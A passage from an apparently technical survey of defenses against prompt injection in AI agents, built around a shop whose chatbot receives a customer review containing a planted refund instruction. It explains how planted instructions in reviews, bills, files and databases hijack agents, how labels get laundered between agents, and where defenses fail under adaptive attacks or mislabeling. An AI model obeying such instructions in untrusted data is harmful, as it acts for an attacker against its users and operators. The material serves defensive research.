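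Hiding text in variables solves this only when the agent can choose its steps without reading the text. Costa and colleagues found that it can't do so in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and about 43% of its messaging and 44% of its banking tasks. A typical banking task is to read a bill and pay it according to the instructions it contains. Hiding text is even harder when the agent has to look at a screen. In Foerster and colleagues' system, the planning model had to prepare for whatever might appear, so its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

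Another approach is to restrict the format of the quarantined model's answers. FIDES can require a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then allow a consequential action that depends on a yes or no from untrusted text, because a yes or no can't contain a planted instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests. The restriction wouldn't protect the shop from a false claim, since an attacker could still get the model to answer "yes" when asked whether the manufacturer has recalled the kettle.

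Software can also try to narrow down which inputs affected the model's output. Costa and colleagues mention a method that looks for a smaller set of messages that would have produced a similar response, and gives the output only those messages' labels. Other systems ask a language model to trace the flow of information. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), tracking variables preserves a guarantee that asking a model can't provide, but existing methods can be too slow for agents that must respond quickly.

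The remaining option is to ask a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, a system built on top of FIDES. PRUDENTIA gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can avoid steps that would be blocked. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

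Kolluri and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1%, FIDES completed 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA and FIDES completed about the same share of tasks, but PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 interventions across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. No attacks succeeded, partly because the researchers assumed that a person would refuse any harmful action. They acknowledge that people who see too many requests start approving them without much thought.

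OpenAI describes a narrower use of approval in ChatGPT. A mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

The shop can't copy these designs unchanged, because its user is the customer. A customer asked to approve their own refund will presumably say yes, so the request has to go to someone at the shop.

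Garby and colleagues moved endorsement earlier. Their agent, Randori, also writes a program before it reads any outside data, and the program can include a statement to treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. An attacker can't add such a statement later. If the program fails, Randori revises it in an artificial environment before running it on real data, so error messages caused by an attacker can't shape the program. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policy checks. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori's completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% when Garby and colleagues removed endorsement.

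Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both on the same task. The user asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced its contents. Because the user had effectively given the file authority over the payment, labels could stop the attack only by also blocking payment of genuine bills.

### Labels that have to outlast a conversation

A label is also useful only as long as it stays with the data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an account number supplied by an attacker. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed. If the agent saved the number without its label, the software cannot detect that it came from outside. Nous Research's Hermes Agent would have this problem because its memory entries have no field for the source.

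SPA saves each result with its label. When a later request arrives, the planning model sees only a description of what is stored and writes a complete plan. The software checks the whole plan before running it, then retrieves the saved value with its original label. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version with several linked requests. But the label checks lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked version, mostly because many tasks required acting on outside data.

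Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL: one that read a database, one that sent messages, and one that directed the other two. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The directing agent never obeyed this instruction, but it put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planning model added the email to its program.

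Each agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the failure boundary laundering, and it closely resembles what the shop does when it pastes a review into the system message. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. One is a message that the receiving planner can read, and the other is a set of variables that it can't:

```python
messaging_agent(
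    message="Send the provided summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The interpreter blocks any call in which the message depends on a tool's output, and variables keep their labels when they reach the next agent. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 0.85.

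### How far to trust the scores

The table gives each system's main results. They aren't directly comparable, because the models, tasks and policies differ:

| System | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | None within its scope | 77% | 84% undefended |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | None | 50% | 84% undefended |
| PRUDENTIA | AgentDojo, o3-mini | None, by design | 59.1% without human help | 24.3% for an ordinary agent |
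| SPA | AgentDojo | None | 29.0% | 53.0% without label checks |
| Randori | Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 | 75% | 37.5% for CaMeL with checks |

Some of this success comes from planning before reading rather than from labels. Garby and colleagues classified the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, and in 97 of them the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never include. Planning first generally defeats those attacks without any labels.

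The newest models also resist most of the benchmark's attacks without CaMeL. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 without it, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. AgentDojo can therefore no longer show much benefit from CaMeL on the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 might still fail against stronger attacks, since attackers in a large competition had some success against every leading model they tried.

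Most of these tests used attacks prepared in advance. Narisetty and colleagues point out that twelve earlier defenses, mostly filters and specially trained models, also did well on fixed attacks, but researchers then designed attacks for each one that beat most of them more than 90% of the time. In their own test, Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack for Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls with fixed rules instead of source labels. Progent had cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the attack written for it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging for defenses that work outside the model, but it was one handwritten attack on a small model.

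A wrong answer can also reach the user without breaking any rule. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that booked the hotel its user had chosen and then quoted the hotel's reviews, including one with a planted recommendation for a competitor. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack, although the system's policy allowed public reviews to reach the user, as the shop's policy presumably would.

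### What a signature can prove

CaMeL and FIDES track data inside one application. When data passes to another company's software, its label has to travel with it, and the recipient needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed the label. FIDES provides a metadata field for such labels on each message and on each part of a tool's result. A digital signature can show that a message came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since it was signed.

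- *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing every prompt. When an agent writes a new prompt based on an earlier one, the new prompt includes the earlier one's signature, and it can add restrictions but not remove them.
- *A2AS* (2025) puts tags around each prompt containing a hash, a short code computed from its content, origin and other details. The application can reject a prompt whose hash doesn't match.
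- *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) treats a tool request from a model as a proposal. The software signs it only if it hasn't expired and complies with the policy.

Anthropic already signs Claude's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the signatures let Anthropic confirm that Claude produced a block of reasoning that an application sends back, but outsiders can't use them to check where the block came from.

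None of these signatures shows that a text is safe to obey. Suppose the shop signs its second request, with the review inside the system message. The signature is valid and proves that nobody altered the request on the way to the provider, but the planted sentence was already there when the shop signed. The rule against removing restrictions wouldn't help either, since the shop's own instructions allow some refunds.

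A signature on the review alone would be more useful. If the service that hosts the reviews signed each one, the shop's software could recognize the key and label the review untrusted, even if the reviewer had written that it came from the shop. But the software would have to keep the review separate from the shop's instructions, or at least keep its label. Once the shop combines the two and signs the result, the provider sees only the shop's signature.

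### If the label is wrong from the start

All of these systems have to take some labels on trust. FIDES normally labels the first system and user messages as trusted. PRUDENTIA makes the same assumption, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks hidden in a system prompt or tool description. If the shop adopted one of these systems but still pasted the review into the system message, the likely results would be these:

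| System | Likely effect of the shop's mistake |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | The planning model reads the review as part of its instructions and may write a refund into the program |
| FIDES and PRUDENTIA | The conversation stays trusted, so the policy allows the refund |
| SPA | The planning model may include a refund, and results wrongly saved as trusted keep that label in later conversations |
| Multi-CaMeL | The first agent treats the review as trusted and can pass its instruction to the others |
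| Signed prompts | The signature is valid |

The shop might be worse off with PRUDENTIA than with an ordinary agent that requires approval for every refund. PRUDENTIA saves people time by asking for approval only when the labels fail a check. Here the labels would pass, so nobody would have a chance to notice the strange refund.

Text can also be mislabeled in other ways. Narisetty and colleagues, citing Willison, note that an attacker may trick a user into pasting text into the chat, where it counts as the user's own. Tool descriptions from outside servers are another likely source of wrong labels, because CaMeL and FIDES trust them. SPA has an optional mode that hides these descriptions from the planning model. The model instead describes the tools it needs, and the software searches for them but often fails to find a match.

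Developers may also forget a label. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Garby and colleagues' language does the same. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) takes the safer approach of treating data from an unidentified source as hostile. As with screening filters, the stricter default makes a mistake easier to notice, because forgetting to label the shop's returns policy would stop legitimate refunds. Neither default helps when a label is wrong.

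*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes another system that passes on the lowest trust level, and acknowledges that this approach shifts the burden to whoever labels the data on arrival. The labels have to be detailed as well as correct. If a tool returns a product's price and reviews together and the integrator gives both one label, either the price is marked untrusted or the reviews are marked trusted.

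The shop has the best chance of labeling reviews correctly in the function that reads them from the database, because every review passes through it before the code joins it to anything else. If the tracking starts there and covers ordinary string operations, as it does in Garby and colleagues' language, joining a review to the instructions would make the whole system message untrusted and stop refunds until someone fixed the mistake. If the tracking starts only when the finished request reaches the agent, the review is by then already part of a trusted message.

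## Can the source of each token be built into the model?

Researchers have built models that receive a source label for every token, separately from the text, so nothing an attacker writes can change the label. In tests, some of these models resisted planted instructions far better than ordinary models did. But the integrator's code still assigns the labels, and no published study appears to have measured how such a model behaves when an application labels a stranger's text as the application's own.

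### Why label every token

A role marker shows where a message begins, but the tokens after it carry no sign of their source, and outside text can imitate a marker. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that if a model separates instructions from data by content alone, there will always be some text that it misclassifies. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) adds that a token's position doesn't prove its source either, and calls for a permanent tag that users can't write.

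Such tags can simply be a second list of numbers. For the shop's first request, the application could send a 0 with each token of the fixed instructions, a 2 with each token of the customer's question and a 3 with each token of the review. If the reviewer writes that the review comes from the shop, each token of the review still gets a 3.

The model must also learn to act on the numbers, and an unforgeable label doesn't guarantee that it will.

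### From reserved markers to labeled tokens

The early defenses still used markers. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) had the application submit its instructions and the outside data separately. Its software put reserved tokens between the two and deleted any copies of those tokens from the data. The researchers then trained Llama-7B and Mistral-7B partly on examples where the data contained an extra instruction and the correct answer ignored it.

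Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time after this training. One of them, a fake answer followed by a new instruction, had succeeded 96% of the time before. But Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses the model's internal calculations to search for effective strings, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

*SecAlign* (2024) changed the training by using pairs of answers, one to the real instruction and one to the planted instruction, to teach the model to prefer the first. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) refined this by varying the position of the planted instruction and using the model's own answers as examples.

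Later tests were less favorable. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model by trial and error against each defense. The attacks succeeded up to 82% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, and up to 85% against gpt-oss-20b trained with the same recipe. When the prompt began with five worked examples, the Meta-SecAlign model also scored only 16% on a test of academic knowledge, compared with 56% for its base model. It often answered one of the examples instead of the final question.

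In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) labeled each token with its source. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. They had the model learn an additional embedding for each of four sources (system, user, data and the model's own output) and added it to the embedding of every token from that source. Without any attacks in its training, Llama-2-13B resisted 66% of simple planted instructions with these labels and 51% with reserved markers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extended the method with a second set of learned embeddings.

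*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, splitting each embedding into pairs of numbers and turning every pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The same word therefore has clearly different embeddings as an instruction and as data, and the rotation adds no parameters for the model to learn. Across six models trained without attack examples, one set of injections succeeded on average 14.7% of the time with markers and 4.9% with rotation. Segment embeddings trained in the same way brought little or no average improvement on the indirect injections.

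This may be partly because the label fades in later layers. In one Llama model, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens just after the segment embeddings were added, but in later layers it did about as well as on a model without them. With ASIDE, the two kinds of token remained easier to tell apart.

When Shilov and colleagues later adapted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, the model lost most of its ability to call tools. It completed 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the agent benchmark used for CaMeL and FIDES, and almost none of those in three other benchmarks. Zverev and colleagues had tested ASIDE only on single exchanges without tools.

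Another way to prevent fading is to add the label again at every layer. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, compared this with the two earlier methods, using the same preference training for all three. The table shows how often a GCG attack made each model print "hacked!":

| Model | Reserved markers | Segment embeddings | Label at every layer |
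|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

Repeating the label worked best on all three models, while segment embeddings did worse than markers on the smallest one.

### Provenance-Aware Transformers

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, went further and used the labels to limit which tokens the model can draw on. They call the result a Provenance-Aware Transformer. It has four source classes, or rings, which would apply to the shop's first request as follows:

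| Ring | Source | Text in the shop's request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operator | Fixed instructions |
| 1 | The model's own output | Call to the review search |
| 2 | User, or other content the application permits | Customer's question |
| 3 | Untrusted outside source | Review |

The first change resembles segment embeddings. If tᵢ is the token at position i and rᵢ is its ring, the model's input at that position is:

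xᵢ = E_tok(tᵢ) + α · E_org(rᵢ)

E_tok gives the token's ordinary embedding, and E_org gives a learned embedding for its ring. The number α scales the ring embedding. It starts at 0.1, and training can raise it if the ring embedding is too small relative to other values to have much effect.

The second change affects attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The model computes a query qᵢ for the attending token and a key kⱼ for each token it might attend to. It scores each pair by how well the query and key match. Zhang and colleagues add a number to this score that depends only on the two rings:

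aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here d is the length of the query, and B is a table of 16 numbers that all the layers share. Before the second stage of training, 14 of the numbers are set to zero. The other two, which apply when a token from the user or from the model's own output attends to an untrusted token, are both set to a large negative number, −δ. Training can then adjust all 16.

A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the model is writing its reply and attends to just three tokens, and that B subtracts 5 for untrusted text. All the scores are invented for illustration:

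| Token attended to | Score without B | Share | Score with B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the shop's instructions | 1 | 21.2% | 1 | 49.5% |
| From the customer's question | 1 | 21.2% | 1 | 49.5% |
| From the planted sentence | 2 | 57.6% | −3 | 0.9% |

The bias divides the planted token's weight by e⁵, or about 148, before the shares are calculated. The bias is the same however the planted text is worded, but wording that matched the query better would raise the token's original score and offset some of the reduction.

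A longer text also needs a larger bias to keep its share of the attention low. If the review had 300 tokens with an original score of 2 each, subtracting 5 from each score would still leave them with about 73% of the attention together. Subtracting 15 would cut their share to about 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the value they used. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) describes subtracting infinity for forbidden pairs, which reduces their attention to exactly zero.

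B starts with no penalty for system tokens that attend to untrusted text. Zhang and colleagues consider such a penalty unnecessary because the system prompt always comes first, and a token can attend only to earlier ones. This reasoning doesn't hold for applications that add system messages partway through a conversation, as Anthropic's API allows. A system message placed after the review could take in information from it, and the model's reply could then attend to that system message without penalty.

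### How Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it

Zhang and colleagues adapted four existing models in two stages. The first used 105,000 ordinary examples, including conversations, math problems and code, to train the models to work with the new parts. The second used 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contained a planted instruction and a correct answer that did not follow it.

They tested LLaMA-3-8B on new examples built like the training data (SEP) and on three sets of attacks from other sources. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the training, they also trained a version on the same data without the rings:

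| Test | Original model | Same training, no rings | With rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 32.50% | 0.80% | 0.69% |
| PI-Attack | 21.30% | 2.32% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.14% | 8.62% | 0.00% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.22% | 0.33% | 0.00% |

Training alone accounts for almost all of the improvement on SEP. The rings helped more with unfamiliar attacks, especially on Mistral-7B, where the attack success rate on PI-Attack was 17.77% without them and 0.03% with them. The DataSentinel percentages imply that the test had only 58 attacks, so a model that stopped all of them could still have a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

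Zhang and colleagues also ran two white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see the model's weights. GCG succeeded 50.71% of the time against the original LLaMA model, 3.19% without rings and 1.44% with them. The results table lists NeuralExec's success rates, in the same order, as 48.44%, 19.69% and 1.56%, but the text gives 47.81% for the original model and 0.87% for the one with rings. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

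Both attacks searched for a single string that would work across many examples. An attacker who optimized a separate string for each target might do better. Shilov and colleagues tested this kind of attack against their own attention-based defense. The attackers needed about three times as much computing power as they did against an undefended model, but they still reached a 50% success rate.

To measure ordinary usefulness, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of the original model. A score of 50% means the two were equally good:

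| Model | Same training, no rings | With rings |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 57.1% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 58.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 42.7% |

Mistral clearly got worse, though it lost less with the rings than without them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to a weakness particular to Mistral. They also write that LLaMA scored at or above 50% and that the rings made no statistically detectable difference to it. LLaMA's 48.8% with the rings is close to parity, but it is more than nine points below its score without them, a gap that chance would rarely produce with 805 prompts.

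The first training stage was important for usefulness but not for security. When Zhang and colleagues skipped it, LLaMA's score fell to 28.7%, but attacks succeeded about as rarely as before.

### Labels that mark only the attack

In the second training stage, Zhang and colleagues inserted each planted instruction into a document and labeled only the instruction as Ring 3. They labeled the rest of the document as Ring 2, the same as the user's text. The labels given to the model therefore marked exactly which words were the attack.

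A real application couldn't do this. The shop knows that a stranger wrote the review, but not which sentence in it is addressed to an AI system. If it knew, it could delete that sentence. The shop can label the whole review either as Ring 3, which also suppresses the useful part, or as Ring 2, which doesn't suppress the planted sentence.

The SEP test has the same weakness because its examples come from the same procedure. Zhang and colleagues don't specify how they labeled the documents in the other three tests. They also report only how often attacks succeeded, not how often the model still completed the legitimate task, so a model that couldn't read the document at all would get a perfect score.

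The usefulness test consists of open-ended requests, apparently without any untrusted documents, so it doesn't measure whether the model can still use facts from Ring 3.

Zhang and colleagues say they aim to prevent untrusted text from giving instructions, even if it influences the answer in other ways. But the attention bias treats an instruction and a fact in the same ring identically, and they acknowledge that it suppresses legitimate retrieved content as strongly as an attack. For the shop, this would defeat the purpose of the review search, since the answer to the customer's question about leaks may be in the review. Another experiment is consistent with the bias suppressing content regardless of type. Zhang and colleagues put jailbreak prompts in Ring 3, without having trained the models on any, and none succeeded on the three models they tested.

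They suggest putting trusted and untrusted documents in separate rings. That would help with a company's own manuals but not with customer reviews, which are both useful and untrusted. They also suggest combining a weaker bias with a filter for suspicious passages, but this would again make the defense depend partly on wording.

### Reading untrusted text without obeying it

Heads of Security, Shilov and colleagues' defense, avoids much of this problem. A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads, which specialize in different functions. Zhang and colleagues apply the same bias to every head, while Shilov and colleagues let each head learn how much to reduce its attention to untrusted text. A head involved in following instructions can then give little attention to the review while another still attends to it.

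The method changes very little of the model. For gpt-oss-20b, Shilov and colleagues trained 18,432 parameters, compared with 38 million for SecAlign. After training, most attention heads attended relatively less to untrusted text, and a minority attended more. Role probes like those of Ye and colleagues showed that the model also identified tool output as tool output more reliably.

In their agent tests, Shilov and colleagues labeled all or nearly all outside text as untrusted, as a real application could. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on two benchmarks:

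| Benchmark | Measure | Original model | With Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 23.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed when not attacked | 53.7% | 58.5% |
| AgentDyn | Successful attacks | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | Tasks completed when not attacked | 33.7% | 18.3% |

The AgentDojo result shows that a model can use the contents of tool results while largely resisting instructions in them. On AgentDyn, however, the same model completed only about half as many tasks as before.

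With this defense, the trained attackers described earlier succeeded at most 10% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and 1% against Llama-3.3-70B. Without a defense, the rates were 97% and 99%.

The model also became less likely to report an attack. When asked to summarize emails and flag any planted instructions, gpt-oss-20b flagged 11% of those instructions before the change and 3% after. An integrator who relies on these warnings would miss more attempts, even though fewer succeed.

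### When the application gets the label wrong

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't control how the application assigns labels. They consider this realistic because the application already has information on whether text came from the system prompt, the user or an outside document. But the shop discards that information when it joins the review to its instructions, and a chatbot plugin that accepts forged system messages lets a visitor choose the label. Shilov and colleagues state that their method doesn't determine which sources are trusted.

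If the shop used a Provenance-Aware Transformer for its second request, the review would be in Ring 0. In the softmax example, the planted token would again receive 57.6% of the attention, since B has no penalty for Ring 0. The token's embedding would also mark it as the operator's text, and the training teaches the model to follow Ring 0 instructions unconditionally. The planted sentence might therefore have more influence than in an ordinary model.

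With Heads of Security, the review and the instructions would both have the trusted label, so no head could use the label to treat them differently. When all of the input has one label, the adjustments cancel out and the model behaves exactly as it did before the change. In practice the role markers have their own label, so the model's behavior wouldn't be exactly the same, but the defense would give the shop little protection.

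Unlike labels in information-flow control, labels inside the model also don't follow information into new text. Under Zhang and colleagues' scheme, if the model paraphrases a review, later tokens can attend to the paraphrase without the penalty that applies to the review.

Zhang and colleagues' models depend heavily on the labels. When the researchers set B to zero in the fully trained LLaMA model, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time across the four tests, compared with 17% to 33% for the original model. The training seems to have made the model more likely to obey planted instructions once the bias was gone, perhaps because it had learned to rely on the bias instead of on signs of an attack in the text.

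This experiment doesn't measure mislabeling, because the planted text still had the Ring 3 embedding and lacked only the attention bias. In the shop's case, the embedding would be wrong too. The effect of removing the bias also varied by model, with Mistral obeying only 8% of the planted instructions in SEP.

In the closest test, Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 examples with an instruction planted in the data and gave only the planted tokens the embeddings for instructions. The ASIDE model followed the planted instructions almost twice as often as when those tokens had the correct data embeddings. This shows that a wrong label can weaken the defense. But the rest of the document was still labeled correctly, whereas an application that makes the shop's mistake mislabels all of it.

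Two other studies tested defenses outside the model by giving them wrong labels. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a check on what an agent may do based on its saved memories. No attack succeeded when the researchers changed 10% of the source labels to "history", but 8.8% of attacks succeeded when they forged 10% of the confirmations. The paper excludes such forgery from the threats the defense is meant to handle.

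*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) examined PACT, which checks each argument of a tool call according to its role and source. PACT kept 88% security when half of the roles were wrong at random and some backup rules were in place. When the researchers labeled every argument that determines an action's target as mere content, security fell to 40%. The backup rules also gave no protection when PACT treated a tool's output as more trustworthy than it was. The shop's mistake is also systematic, because one line of code gives every review the same wrong label.
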